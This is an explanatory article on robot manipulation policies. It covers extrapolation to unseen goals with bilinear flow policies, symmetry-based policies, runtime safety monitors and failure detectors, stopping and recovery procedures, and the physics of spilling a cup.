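Training on more varied layouts enlarges the demonstrated region but doesn't help with goals that remain outside it. *Bilinear Flow Policy* (Jung, Sangeetha and colleagues, 2026) presents a policy designed for those goals. It succeeded at them in 79% of simulated runs and in 50% of runs on a real arm, where a standard policy trained on the same demonstrations succeeded in 18%. The paper also proposes two checks that developers can run in advance to estimate which policies and which new goals will produce poor results.

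### A known case plus a difference

In one task, the robot picks up a mug and puts it on a plate. Suppose the demonstrated plates stood between 0 and 40 cm along a table, and the new plate is at −20 cm. The computer picks a demonstrated case as its anchor, for example the plate at 10 cm, and describes the new case as that anchor plus a difference of −30 cm. The demonstrations already include the plate at 10 cm, and they also include a difference of −30 cm, from the plate at 35 cm to the one at 5 cm, so only the combination of anchor and difference is new.

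The idea comes from Netanyahu, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Extrapolate*. They train a network on pairs of demonstrated cases, so that it learns how the correct output depends on an anchor a and a difference d. The output has to take the form

output = f₁(d) × g₁(a) + f₂(d) × g₂(a) + … + fᵣ(d) × gᵣ(a)

Each f depends only on the difference and each g only on the anchor. The network can learn the f values for −30 cm from some pairs of plates and the g values for the plate at 10 cm from other pairs, then multiply them for a combination absent from its training data. An ordinary network that receives the difference and the anchor together has no such restriction, and its output for a new combination could be almost anything.

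Two products are enough to compute where the hand should let go of the mug: 1 × a + d × 1 = 10 − 30 = −20 cm. A real motion needs more products because the arm's whole path changes with the plate.

The method's reach is limited because no two demonstrated plates are more than 40 cm apart, so −40 cm is the furthest position the computer can represent with a familiar difference. Netanyahu and colleagues found the same limit when they fitted one-dimensional curves, where predictions stayed accurate for about one width of the training range beyond its edge. The method worked well on repeating patterns but much less well on polynomials, even though a polynomial of degree n can be written exactly as n + 1 such products. Training may therefore fail to find a suitable formula even when one exists.

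Earlier robots that used this method received exact coordinates and produced one answer for each situation. Jung and colleagues extended it to camera images and to tasks with several good answers. Their policy uses a network trained by other researchers to turn the images into a list of numbers, then appends the hand's state and the goal's coordinates. It compares two situations by subtracting one list from the other. To choose an anchor, the computer first looks for a demonstration whose goal differs from the new one by a familiar amount. A second learned model then picks a moment in that demonstration from the phase the robot is now in, such as the approach to the mug.

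The policy generates each chunk of actions by flow matching, a relative of diffusion that moves random numbers step by step towards a usable chunk. The bilinear formula sets the velocity of each number at each step:

vₖ = fₖ₁(d; A, s) × gₖ₁(a; A, s) + … + fₖᵣ(d; A, s) × gₖᵣ(a; A, s)

Here A is the partly formed chunk, s goes from 0 to 1 as the chunk is formed, and k is the index of one number in it. Most of the simulated tests used r = 32 products. The random start lets the policy produce any of several valid motions. If half the demonstrators had passed an obstacle on the left and half on the right, a policy that averaged their motions would steer into the obstacle.

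### What the guarantee assumes

Jung and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, the policy's error at unseen goals is at most a fixed multiple of its training error. Two of these assumptions matter most in practice.

The first assumption is low-rank structure. A small number of products must describe how the anchor and the difference together determine the action, and the same products must still hold for the new combinations. A shelf that hangs over the table only to the left of −10 cm would break this assumption, because the correct motion changes abruptly there and comparing plates at 0 to 40 cm would not reveal the change.

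The second is coverage, which means that the difference between the new case and its anchor must resemble differences that occurred between training cases. A developer can check this one, at least roughly, because a computer can list all the training differences.

The guarantee is too loose to serve as a safety limit. For squared error, the multiple includes the factor 1 + 64M⁴/σ⁴, where M is the largest value the formula has to produce and σ measures how strongly the training data exercise every product. With r products, M⁴/σ⁴ is at least r², so for r = 32 the factor is at least 65,000. The theorem is more useful for explaining which properties help. Jung and colleagues write that their methods for choosing anchors and representing images make the coverage conditions plausible but "do not certify them".

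### Results at unseen goals

The simulated tests covered five tasks: pushing a cube, moving a ball with a robotic hand, turning a pen, stacking cubes and picking one up. Two tasks had an easier and a harder version, making seven settings. In most settings, the demonstrated goals were on one side of the workspace and the unseen goals on the other. For example, the robot learned to push a cube to targets 0–30 cm to one side of the centre line, then had to push it up to 30 cm to the other side. No unseen range extended more than about one training width beyond the edge of the demonstrated range, so these tests stay within the range where the method is expected to work.

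For every setting, Jung and colleagues trained three copies of each policy and ran each copy on 100 familiar and 100 unseen goals. The table gives average success rates in percent for policies that used camera images.

| Policy | Simulation, familiar goals | Simulation, unseen goals | Real arm, familiar goals | Real arm, unseen goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bilinear Flow Policy | 97 | 79 | 97 | 50 |
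| Earlier bilinear method | 96 | 58 | 100 | 39 |
| Policy with built-in symmetry | 96 | 42 | – | – |
| Standard flow policy | 91 | 30 | 85 | 18 |

Success rates varied widely around the 79% average. The policy succeeded in 99% of runs when the hand had to move a ball that always started in the same place, but in 54% when the ball's starting position varied too. Stacking cubes was hardest, at 48%. When the policies received exact positions from the simulator instead of images, the Bilinear Flow Policy averaged 96%. Much of the remaining difficulty therefore seems to come from computing useful differences from images. In a separate comparison, replacing the ready-made image network with one trained from scratch on the demonstrations lowered the policy's success at unseen goals from 76% to 45%.

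The real robot was a Kinova arm with seven joints. For the mug task, the researchers recorded 127 demonstrations with the plate in one part of the table and ran 100 trials with the plate elsewhere. In the second task, the robot picked up a pipette and inserted it into a test tube in a rack with 32 holes. People demonstrated the insertion at a two-by-five block of ten holes, and the robot had to do it at the other 22.

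The new policy succeeded in 51% of the mug trials and 50% of the pipette trials, compared with 45% and 34% for the earlier bilinear method. The mug difference is small enough that it could be due to chance (statistical tests for such comparisons come later), and each real-world figure comes from a single trained copy. Mug trials failed more often when the plate was farther from the demonstrated positions.

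The standard policy often failed to grasp the mug or pipette, even though both stood exactly where they had in the demonstrations and only the destination had changed. An unfamiliar value in the input can evidently disturb a part of the motion that shouldn't depend on it. The standard policy also received the goal's coordinates directly, so giving a policy explicit positions is not enough to make it extrapolate.

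The earlier bilinear method failed differently. It chose its anchor by elapsed time, so when the robot fell behind the demonstration, the difference between the two became unlike those in its training data, and the arm froze.

Jung and colleagues also considered whether their bilinear policy did better only because its simple structure kept it from overfitting. They replaced the networks in both the bilinear policy and the standard one with a more powerful transformer. Success at unseen goals rose from 59% to 69% for the bilinear policy but fell from 30% to 20% for the standard one. Inside the demonstrated region, all these versions succeeded in 94–99% of runs, so a developer who tested the upgraded standard policy only there would not have seen that it failed more often at unseen goals.

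### Two checks before the robot moves

The first check is the training loss on held-out demonstrations, all from inside the demonstrated region. Within each task, Jung and colleagues ranked saved versions of each policy, 180 versions in all, by this loss and by their error at unseen goals. For the bilinear policy, the 20% of versions with the highest held-out loss ranked about 48 percentile points worse at unseen goals than the 20% with the lowest. If the two rankings matched perfectly, the gap would be 80 points. For the standard policy, a low held-out loss did not reliably mean a low error at unseen goals.

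The second check scores individual cases. The computer stores 20,000 differences between training cases and their anchors. For each new goal, it computes the difference from the chosen anchor and assigns a coverage score based on how well that difference fits among the stored ones. Within each of 42 trained policies, cases with the lowest coverage scores tended to have larger errors than those with the highest.

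Both checks only give a ranking. A developer can use them to choose between two policies or to find the worst of 50 plate positions. But neither check includes a threshold below which a run is safe, so the robot might usually drop the mug even at the best-ranked plate position.

To validate the checks, the researchers recorded eight expert runs per task at unseen goals, replayed the observations to each policy, and calculated its loss against the expert's actions. The policy never controlled the robot, so its errors could not compound, and the test did not measure whether it would complete the task. The observations came from all along the expert's path, but a developer who wants a forecast before the robot moves has only the first camera view. The experiment does not show how well a single score from that view predicts the rest of the run.

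A lower loss also does not always mean better actions. Cowling found that for the policies he trained with diffusion or flow matching, held-out loss rose two- to five-fold during training, while the error of the actions they finally produced stayed level or fell by up to 29%. Stopping each run at its lowest loss would have ended it a tenth of the way through the planned training. The loss measures how well the network repairs a corrupted demonstration at every level of corruption, and a network can get worse at this while its finished actions improve. It is unknown whether the Bilinear Flow Policy behaves the same way.

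Action error does not reliably predict success. Kripner and Straka (2026), in *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data*, trained π0.5 to move a chess king between named squares and ran each simulated policy 1,000 times. With 100 demonstrations, the version with the lowest held-out loss never succeeded. Across five training sets of different sizes, action error after about 79,000 updates was always 22–24 mm, yet success ranged from 8% to 48%. Most failures after the king was gripped came from toppling it, which average action error does not measure.

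In Huang and colleagues' test with objects outside the training area, however, lower action error usually went with more successes. Together with the finding that held-out loss predicts error at unseen goals, this suggests that held-out loss might also predict success, but nobody has tested that, and the two studies used different policies and error measures. Huang and colleagues also found that ordinary squared error ranked five policies almost backwards when the policies differed only in the amount of training data.

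Neither check was tested against collisions or spills. A coverage score measures how familiar a difference is, but even when the difference is familiar, the arm can still hit a bottle outside the demonstrated area.

### Symmetry as the rule

Instead of learning how actions change from case to case, a developer can specify it. If the plate and mug both turn by 90° around the robot, the correct motion should turn by 90° as well. In symbols, a policy π has this property, called equivariance, if

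π(g · x) = g · π(x)

for every scene x and every permitted rotation or shift g. *SE(3)-Equivariant Diffusion Policy in Spherical Fourier Space* (2025) builds the rule into the network for all rotations and shifts in three dimensions and proves that the policy's output then transforms correctly with the scene. The policy needs no demonstrations of the rotated scene.

The proof concerns the policy's output, but success depends on whether the rotated motion is still right. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does the Symmetry Break?*, tested this on a simulated arm that had learned to insert a part into a vertical hole. They tilted the hole and rotated the policy's inputs and actions to match, so that the inputs still showed a vertical hole. From a start just above the hole, success fell from 91% to 45% when the hole was tilted 45° away from the robot. The robot's base and the direction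 of gravity had not tilted with the hole, so the arm had different joint angles and a different stiffness along the hole, and the load on its hand pulled sideways relative to the hole. When the researchers corrected for these differences in the simulator, success at 45° returned to 87%. With the hole tilted 30° towards the robot, the arm was almost at a joint limit and success was 13%.

Obstacles and contacts also break the symmetry, as *Partially Equivariant Reinforcement Learning in Symmetry-Breaking Environments* (2025) points out. The object may also have less symmetry than its outline. In *Morphological Symmetries of Deformable Objects*, Morandi, Friedl and colleagues (2026) give the example of a square cloth with a hem along one edge. The hem's extra weight rules out any symmetry that moves that edge. They show that a robot can rely only on symmetries shared by the object, its surroundings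 and the task. A full cup can turn about a vertical axis without spilling, but a policy that also treated tipping it sideways as a symmetry would spill the drink.

In Jung and colleagues' simulations, the policy with built-in symmetry had a 78% success rate at unseen goals when given exact positions, but 42% when given images. Its results depended heavily on the developer's choices. Assuming a different symmetry lowered success on one task from 26% to 6%, and moving the camera directly overhead raised success on another from 59% to 80%. Success at familiar goals did not reliably show which choice was better. The main tests put the symmetric policy at some disadvantage because they used one common camera that did not suit it.

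When the symmetry is real, specifying it should be safer than learning it, because a specified rule holds exactly and has no one-width limit. The bilinear policy is more useful when nobody can write the rule down. Neither approach provides information about an obstacle that is missing from the demonstrations and that the developer did not specify.

### Safer attempts or more of them

If a robot has to attempt unseen goals anyway, the bilinear policy, with its 50% success rate, would fail about 50 times in 100 attempts, compared with about 82 for the standard policy, which succeeds 18% of the time. If the same share of failures did damage under both policies, the bilinear one would reduce damage by almost 40%. The difference is larger per finished job, with about one failure for every success instead of four or five.

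But an owner who wouldn't send a robot with an 18% success rate to new goals unattended might try it at 50%. In 200 attempts, the better policy would fail about 100 times, more than the roughly 82 failures of the worse one in 100 attempts. If the robot would otherwise have stayed inside the demonstrated region, each of the better policy's failures is an added risk.

The failures may also become more serious, because a robot that gets further before it fails is more likely to be holding something. Jung and colleagues scored partial progress through each task, and if successful runs count as complete, their averages give a rough estimate of how far the failed runs got. Failed mug runs got about 31% of the way with the bilinear policy and 21% with the standard one. For the pipette, the figures were 58% and 52%. These differences are small, and the harm per failure would have to rise by about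 two-thirds to cancel the benefit of fewer failures, so on this evidence a single attempt probably does become safer.

That is an inference, because the researchers did not report collisions or dropped objects. Their progress score for the mug counts reaching, grasping, lifting, releasing, placing it on the plate and withdrawing, in that order. If the robot releases the mug beside the plate, it has therefore completed four of the six stages, whether the mug lands upright on the table or breaks on the floor.

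The policy also predicts only 0.8 seconds of movement at a time and carries out the first 0.4 seconds before looking again, so nobody can reject a whole path in advance, the way Conkey and Hermans did. The coverage score could partly replace that check if the owner set a minimum and the robot did not attempt any goal that scored below it. Jung and colleagues did not measure how success changes with coverage, so the right minimum is unknown. Until someone measures it, an owner with a breakable mug has reason to record more demonstrations around the new plate, because the same policy succeeded in 98% of its runs at familiar plate positions.

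## Monitors that keep a policy where it is expected to succeed

A coverage score rates a goal before the robot moves, so it can't catch a policy that starts well and then drifts as its errors compound. A runtime monitor repeats the check throughout the run. Some monitors only raise an alarm. Others also change the robot's commands to keep it in a safe set, the states from which engineers expect the policy to finish its task. One monitor of the second kind raised a real arm's success rate from 20–25% to 100%, but only with objects within 5 cm and 30° of their demonstrated poses.

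### The condition at the edge of a safe set

The robot's hand can be treated as a point moving over a table top, with a closed curve drawn around all the positions from which the policy can finish its task. Inside the curve, the point can move in any direction without leaving immediately. It stays within the curve if and only if, whenever it reaches the curve, it moves inwards or along it. The mathematician Mitio Nagumo published the general form of this condition in 1942.

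A set is control-invariant if, at every point on its boundary, the robot has at least one command that keeps it in the set. Other commands may still take the robot out, so the system has to choose one that keeps it in.

To turn the picture into a calculation, engineers use a function h that is positive inside the set, zero on its edge and negative outside. The gradient ∇h points in the direction in which h rises fastest, which at the edge is inwards. For a hand moving with velocity v, Nagumo's condition is

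∇h · v ≥ 0 wherever h = 0

Suppose the safe set is a circle of 10 cm radius, with h = 100 − x² − y². At the point (10, 0), ∇h is (−20, 0). Its dot product with a velocity of (−1, 3) is 20, so the hand moves back into the circle, while a velocity of (1, 3) gives −20 and the hand leaves. Binny and colleagues reverse the sign of this test for obstacles, because their function is positive inside the obstacle.

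A real arm needs time to change direction, so a controller that waits until h reaches zero may act too late. The standard barrier condition slows the approach to the edge:

∇h · v ≥ −αh

With α = 1 per second, a hand 6 cm from the centre of the circle may move outwards at up to 5.3 cm per second. The limit falls to 1.1 cm per second at 9 cm and to zero at the edge.

A hand that never moves also satisfies the condition, so staying in the set is useful only if the policy finishes its task from there. Nagumo's theorem does not provide a way to find such a set.

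### A guarantee that equals the best observed success rate

Ahmed, Akash and Begum (2026), in *To Do or Not to Do*, proposed finding the set from what the robot's camera can see. They generate many hand poses around the demonstrated ones and keep those that pass tests of visibility and recognisability. The visibility test projects the target object into the camera image and gives a score that falls as the object moves away from the centre and is zero once it leaves the frame. The recognisability test renders the view from the new pose and feeds it to the policy's own image network, which turns it into 512 numbers. The score falls as these numbers move away from those of the demonstrated views, relative to how much the demonstrated views vary. A further filter removes poses that are too close to the table, too near to or far from the object, or tilted too far from straight down.

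They say a policy has an execution guarantee from a set if it achieves its "maximum attainable task success rate" when it starts there. In practice, they take this to be the best rate they observed under conditions like those of the demonstrations, so a policy that never did better than 40% would satisfy the definition by succeeding 40% of the time. Their formal version is much stronger because it requires the robot to eventually reach the goal in every run that stays in the set, but the experiments can support only the weaker version.

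The argument that the set is control-invariant assumes that the hand can move in any direction the controller commands. The proofs for stable motions rely on the same assumption, which failed when CLFDM's arm touched the table. A clear, familiar view also doesn't ensure that the policy will choose the right action. Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that their set doesn't account for whether the robot can grasp the object.

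During a run, a recovery controller replaces the policy's command u_π with the nearest command u that satisfies a constraint. The constraint printed in the paper is

∇h · u ≤ αh

This constraint has the wrong sign. In the circle example, it limits how fast the hand may move towards the centre but not how fast it may move outwards. At the edge, it permits only commands that lead out of the set or along its boundary, which is the opposite of Nagumo's condition as the paper states it. The printed h is also faulty because it is the product of two scores that are never negative, so every candidate pose passes the test h ≥ 0. Subtracting a threshold would fix this. The results suggest that the robot ran a correct version, but a controller built from the printed formulas would push the robot the wrong way.

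The experiments used two diffusion policies. On a real Franka arm picking up a candy and putting it in a bin, the recovery controller raised success from 50–70% to 82–87%. When the researchers also started the arm from unfamiliar poses, disturbed it during the run and added new objects to the table, the controller raised success from 42–58% to 79–84%. In simulation, one policy reached 100% success on an uncluttered table, but only about 79% when a second object of the same shape stood nearby.

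These are large improvements, but the real robot still failed in at least 13% of runs under its guarantee. The experiment also gives only a rough estimate of a policy's maximum success rate. One policy's best rate on the real arm was 62% without recovery, but it reached 87% with recovery.

### Steering by the worst score to come

In *TAIL-Safe*, Ahmed and Begum (2026) added a test of grasping and looked further ahead. They trained one policy to pick a particular candy out of clutter and another to move an object to a bowl, each on 45 demonstrations recorded by guiding the arm by hand. The monitor gives each proposed action three scores between 0 and 1: how visible the object is to the camera, how familiar the view is, and how closely the hand's next pose matches a good grasp.

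The importance of these scores changes during the motion. The hand should keep the object in view while approaching but has to cover it when grasping. A small network therefore weights the scores according to the robot's state, and h is their weighted sum minus a threshold. It is positive if the situation looks good at that moment. With learned weights, the monitor correctly identified all 152 safe runs and 116 of 118 unsafe ones in a test. With equal weights, it identified none of the safe runs.

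A good score now doesn't rule out trouble three steps later, so a second network estimates a value Q, the worst score the policy will meet from here on. To make training labels, the computer works backwards from the end of a recorded run:

Q now = the smaller of h now and γ × Q at the next step

The run ends with +1 for success or −1 for failure, and γ is 0.99. Without γ, a successful run with scores of 0.6, 0.4, −0.2 and 0.3 gets labels of −0.2, −0.2, −0.2 and 0.3. The first step therefore has a negative label, which is a warning, although its own score was the highest. In a failed run, the final −1 makes the label negative at every step.

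The network needs many failures to learn where the boundary lies. Ahmed and Begum produced them in a digital twin, a simulated copy of the robot and its table. They built it from 100 photographs in about 20 minutes, then moved objects by up to 5 cm, turned them by up to 30° and disturbed the robot's actions. About 40% of the roughly 500 runs per task failed, and because the runs were simulated, the failures damaged nothing.

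On the robot, the monitor lets an action through if Q is zero or more. If Q is negative, the computer changes the action slightly in the direction that raises Q fastest, and repeats this up to ten times. The paper doesn't specify what the arm should do if Q is still negative after that.

This kind of correction needs more than accurate detection of unsafe actions. Ahmed and Begum also trained a classifier that distinguished safe from unsafe actions almost perfectly, but its output was nearly flat across the unsafe region, so it gave no direction to follow. Only 6.9% of its corrections led to a safe action. They therefore shaped Q like a hill that peaked at the actions taken in successful runs, and limited its steepness. In a test that started from 200 unsafe states, the limit on steepness raised the share of successful corrections from 20% to 35%, and the hill shape raised it to 100%.

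The method is based on the idea of Nagumo's condition but doesn't meet its requirements. It has no model of how an action moves the robot and the object, so it can't check that the motion points back into the set. Instead, it finds an action that the network gives a higher score. Ahmed and Begum therefore call the result an empirical safe set.

### From 20–25% to 100%, within 5 cm

The policy alone succeeded in 20% of simulated runs and 25% of real runs of the candy task, and in 23.3% of simulated runs and 20% of real runs of the bowl task. With the monitor, it succeeded in all 200 simulated runs and all 50 real runs of each task.

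Some of these percentages can't be right as printed, since 25% of 50 runs would be 12.5 successes and 23.3% of 200 would be 46.6. Perhaps there were fewer runs without the monitor than stated.

A more serious concern is that the comparison may exaggerate how much the monitor helps, though it probably does help a great deal. In the simulated candy task, the monitor made an average of 0.63 corrections per run, so in at least 37% of the runs it made none and the policy succeeded by itself. Yet the unmonitored policy succeeded in only 20% of runs, and with 200 runs in each condition the difference is too large to be luck. The runs without the monitor may have started from harder positions, or the paper may count corrections in some other way.

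Ahmed and Begum state that Q becomes unreliable when an object is more than 5 cm or 30° from its usual pose, because the network then receives images unlike any in its training. They also found no usable safe set when the arm's pose was far from the demonstrated ones. The smallest displacement in LIBERO-PRO's position tests, 7 cm, is outside this range. The monitor therefore makes a policy more dependable near its demonstrations, but an owner still needs a separate check that the object is close enough for the monitor to work.

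The digital twin is another source of error. It reproduces the scene's appearance and the arm's geometry, but not friction or contact. It predicted success for 8% of the grasps that failed in reality. On held-out data, the monitor wrongly passed only 0.84% of cases as safe, but where the twin supplied the outcomes, that figure is only as accurate as the twin. The safe set is likely to include some unsafe states, especially those where the fingers touch the object.

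The paper's main text also reports an average warning time of 8.2 steps, or 410 milliseconds, before a failure, but an appendix reports 23 milliseconds. A hand moving at 20 cm per second covers about 8 cm in 410 milliseconds and about half a centimetre in 23. The robot receives a new command only every 50 milliseconds, and the camera-based scores are updated every 100, so a 23-millisecond warning would usually come too late to change anything.

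### When copies of a policy agree on the wrong action

A common alternative is to train several copies of a policy from different random starting values and raise an alarm when their actions differ. Ahmed and Begum tested this with five copies on 480 runs of the candy task. The detector's AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen unsafe case a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one, was 0.525. A perfect detector would score 1, and random guessing would score 0.5.

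The copies had learned from the same demonstrations, and when the policy failed, they tended to choose the same wrong action. This fits the earlier evidence of recall. If every copy has learned to reach for the spot where the toaster used to be, they will all agree to go there. TAIL-Safe's score of 0.999 needs some caution, because the labels for individual steps seem closely tied to its scores. Even h, which doesn't look ahead, reached 0.999. But the step labels don't explain the copies' poor result, because the copies also scored 0.525 at picking out whole failed runs.

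Disagreement works better in some other tests. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026) compared just two copies of a large policy. Both copies generate their chunks by flow matching, so they can be given the same half-formed chunk, and the score measures how differently they would change it. Choices such as whether to reach a cup from the left or the right affect this score less than they affect a comparison of finished actions. Across three models, the score's rank correlations with task failure were 0.71, 0.53 and 0.44, compared with 0.50, 0.33 and −0.12 for comparing finished actions.

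As an alarm, the method had an average balanced accuracy of 0.72. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the share of failed runs that set off the alarm and the share of successful runs that don't, so guessing scores 0.5. The method scored 0.79 on LIBERO-Plus and 0.73 on a real arm, where the second copy made each decision take about 1.5 times as long. Four copies scored 0.78, but each decision took 2.5 times as long.

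Lee and Har (2026), in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, avoid training a second copy. They make four altered versions of π0.5 by adding small random changes to some of its weights, then measure how much the actions of all five versions vary. If the training data firmly determine the action, small changes to the weights should hardly affect it. In 6,000 runs on LIBERO-PRO, this method detected failures with an average AUROC of 0.866 and a balanced accuracy of 0.760, compared with 0.814 and 0.712 for drawing five actions from the unaltered model.

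The average includes one weak result. When Lee and Har used the position changes for the Object tasks, π0.5 succeeded in 21% of runs and the AUROC was only 0.640. A detector based on distance from familiar internal states scored 0.369 there, which means it usually rated failed runs as more familiar than successful ones. This may be because a robot repeating a memorised path towards the old position stays in familiar states until it fails.

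No kind of signal is best in every setting. Lee and Har also tested a real arm that had learned to put a green cup in a box but was now given a black cup. A small network trained to detect unfamiliar internal states did best, with an AUROC of 0.948, against 0.862 for the altered weights. On LIBERO-PRO, the same kind of network averaged only 0.736.

Xu, Nguyen and colleagues also rely on unfamiliarity. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025), they trained detectors only on successful runs, since nobody can list every way of failing in advance. Their best detectors averaged a balanced accuracy of about 76% in simulation and 74% on real robots. *SAFE* (2025) uses a detector that learns from failures as well. It reads the internal features of a vision-language-action model, adds less than a millisecond to each decision, and also works on tasks it wasn't trained on. However, it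 needs failed runs to learn from, and the researchers collected 30 for each of 13 real tasks.

| Detector | Signal | AUROC | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five copies, tested by Ahmed and Begum | Variation in finished actions | 0.525 | – |
| Römer and colleagues | Differences between two copies while they form an action | – | 0.72 |
| Lee and Har | Variation after small changes to the weights | 0.866 | 0.76 |
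| Xu and colleagues | Departure from successful runs | – | 0.76 simulated, 0.74 real |
| *SAFE* | Internal features, learned from successes and failures | 0.81–0.82 on familiar tasks, 0.77–0.78 on new ones | – |

The table doesn't rank the methods, because the policies, tasks and kinds of failure differ from row to row. It does show that disagreement can perform better than the near-chance result for five copies. Römer and colleagues tested much larger models under more varied changes, and either difference could explain their better result.

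A robot can succeed in an unfamiliar scene, so *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) raises an alarm only when the camera view is unfamiliar and the policy's actions are also highly variable. Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*. They compute a Gaussian-process variance, as in the cup example, but measure distance between the policy's internal features rather than positions on a table. Their method needs only one copy of the policy, and it identified difficult tasks as well as the two-copy method did in as little as a fiftieth of the time. Separate scores for the camera, the instruction and the arm's state can show which of them is unfamiliar. A score computed after the network has mixed these inputs can also detect an unfamiliar combination of familiar inputs, such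 as the cup on the left with its handle to the right.

### Where to set the alarm

Many of these methods use conformal prediction to set the threshold above which a detector's score raises an alarm. Lee and Har recorded 50 successful runs in familiar conditions, noted the highest score in each, and set the threshold at the second highest of those 50 values. A new successful run from the same conditions then has at most a 5% chance of setting off a false alarm.

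The guarantee limits only false alarms, so a detector that never raised an alarm would satisfy it. The guarantee also no longer holds when conditions change, which is when the owner most needs the monitor. Xu and colleagues taught a robot to fold a towel, then started it with the towel crumpled and an unfamiliar spatula beside it. In another task, they gave it a green towel instead of a white or grey one. With thresholds from the familiar conditions, some detectors flagged nearly every run, including successful ones. Thresholds from the new conditions helped, but setting them requires successful runs there, so the robot must first work there unmonitored.

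When failures are rare, even a moderate false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than correct ones. Suppose a detector catches 63% of failures and raises no alarm on 81% of successes, which is a balanced accuracy of 0.72. If the robot fails in 5% of its runs, 1,000 runs will produce about 32 correct alarms and 180 false ones.

Whether a monitor's false alarms are acceptable depends on the consequences of responding to them. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) calculates these for a robot that stops at every alarm, resets the scene and starts again. A correct alarm cuts short a run that would have failed, while a false one discards a run that would have succeeded and adds a reset. In the two main test conditions, even an ideal detector that recognised every failure at once would give a net benefit only if it raised false alarms in no more than 2.0–3.3% of successful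 runs. The real monitors passed the usual accuracy and timing tests in 61 of 75 comparisons, but in the 15 comparisons between acting on alarms and ignoring them, acting never gave a net benefit.

This calculation counts time and resets but not damage, such as broken mugs, and every failure in the data was a run that timed out in simulation. When failures do damage, each correct alarm prevents more loss, so the owner can tolerate more false ones. An alarm that would be a nuisance on a robot that sorts foam blocks may be worth having on one that carries a glass jug.

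### Stopping, setting down and going back

An alarm improves safety only if the robot responds to it, and stopping suddenly can itself do harm. For example, an arm that brakes hard while holding a full cup may spill it. Gao and colleagues describe the three stop categories in the machinery standard IEC 60204-1. A category 0 stop cuts the power immediately, category 1 brings the machine to a controlled halt and then cuts the power, and category 2 halts it but leaves the power on. A gripper may release its load without power, so an arm holding a jug above a table would usually do better with a category 2 stop, unless leaving the power on is itself dangerous.

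*ARC-2* (2026) gives the example of a robot moving a patient from a bed to a wheelchair. Taking away the robot's authority halfway through the transfer could cause the injury that the safety system is meant to prevent. Under the proposed procedure, the robot first continues its current action until it reaches a safe intermediate state, such as when the patient is supported or the load is on the nearest safe surface. If a handover takes too long, the robot makes a controlled stop. It may cut the power immediately only if it has broken a hard safety limit.

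The controller that performs the last part of the motion must be trustworthy, and an alarm is a reason to doubt the policy. A separate, simpler controller for setting things down would avoid this problem, provided engineers had tested it from the states in which alarms occur. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) addresses the same problem for robots that fall over when they lose power. It defines a second kind of safe set, made up of the states from which a fixed stopping routine brings the robot to a stable pose without a fall or forbidden collision. A monitor learns the boundary of this set in simulation, so that the robot can avoid states from which it could not stop safely. For an arm carrying a cup, the corresponding set would contain the states from which it can stop without spilling the drink.

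Letting the policy continue is sometimes the best response, though in some cases nothing works. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues saved the simulator's state at regular points in each run, then replayed the run from each point many times. Of 66 failed runs by one policy, 14 contained a point from which continuing would probably have succeeded at least half the time. Allowing a short scripted recovery as well raised the number to 34. The other 32 runs had no such point. Under other test conditions, the same script made recovery less likely.

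The recovery script froze the arm, lowered it for six steps if the gripper had been closed, opened the gripper and backed away. This is reasonable for a block held just above a table, but the same movements would drop a jug if the table were further down than expected. A recovery routine therefore needs its own limits on where it may run.

A robot can also back up and try again when a monitor detects a problem. *Rewind-IL* (2026) compares successive chunks of planned actions and, when they become inconsistent, returns the robot to a checkpoint recorded in earlier successful runs. This raised success on real two-armed tasks, both after ordinary failures and after deliberate disturbances. But returning the arm to an earlier pose doesn't undo changes to objects, such as spilled coffee, and if an object has moved, the robot may still face an unfamiliar scene.

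*Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) puts such responses in a fixed order. The robot first brakes using a manoeuvre that engineers have checked in advance, then tries a short reverse movement, then a new plan, and finally asks a person to take over. The paper recommends reporting how often the robot uses each response alongside its collision rate, because a robot can avoid collisions by stopping all the time and not doing its task.

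For a task like pouring coffee, the right order would change during a single run. While the spoon is level, the arm can slow down and hold still with its motors on. Once the spoon has begun to tip, holding still lets the remaining grounds slide out wherever the spoon is, so the safer response may be to turn it upright before stopping.

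## Spilling, cutting and touching people: limits that demonstrations do not state

An engineer who programs a robot to turn a spoon upright before stopping knows that a tipped spoon spills. A policy trained on successful pours lacks this information because its recordings contain no spills, cuts or collisions, and no measure of how close the demonstrator came to one.

Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) give an example of this problem in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*. They recorded 100 demonstrations of a robot arm lifting a bag of Skittles by its closed end, after sealing the opening from the inside so that no sweets could fall out. With an unsealed bag, the policy trained on these demonstrations spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs, and it often lost about 85% of the contents.

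### When a cup spills

Take a straight-sided cup 8 cm wide, with 2 cm of free rim above the coffee. When the cup tilts, the surface of the coffee stays level, so it climbs the wall on the low side. It reaches the rim when

4 cm × tan(tilt) = 2 cm

which gives a tilt of about 27°. Accelerating a level cup sideways has a similar effect. Under a steady acceleration a, the surface settles at a slope of a/g, where g is 9.81 m/s². The coffee reaches the rim at a slope of 0.5, or about 4.9 m/s².

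Tilt and acceleration also combine to cause spills. A cup tilted by 15°, the limit in Fan and colleagues' simulated tests, can tilt less than 12° further before it spills, and accelerating it at 2.0 m/s² away from its low side is enough to spill it. Leaning the cup 15° the other way, into the acceleration, raises the acceleration limit to 8.7 m/s². A fixed tilt limit is therefore too loose for some motions and too strict for others.

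These figures assume that the coffee has settled. If the acceleration starts suddenly, the coffee swings past the slope at which it would settle, up to twice as far if nothing damps it, so a sustained 2.5 m/s² can cause a spill. Rhythmic movement is worse because each swing can add to the last. Coffee 8 cm deep in this cup naturally sloshes about 3.4 times a second. If the hand trembles at that rate, by only 1 mm either side of its path, the coffee reaches the rim within a couple of seconds with little damping. The tremble has a mean squared error of 0.005 cm², a fiftieth of that of the jagged half-centimetre S described earlier.

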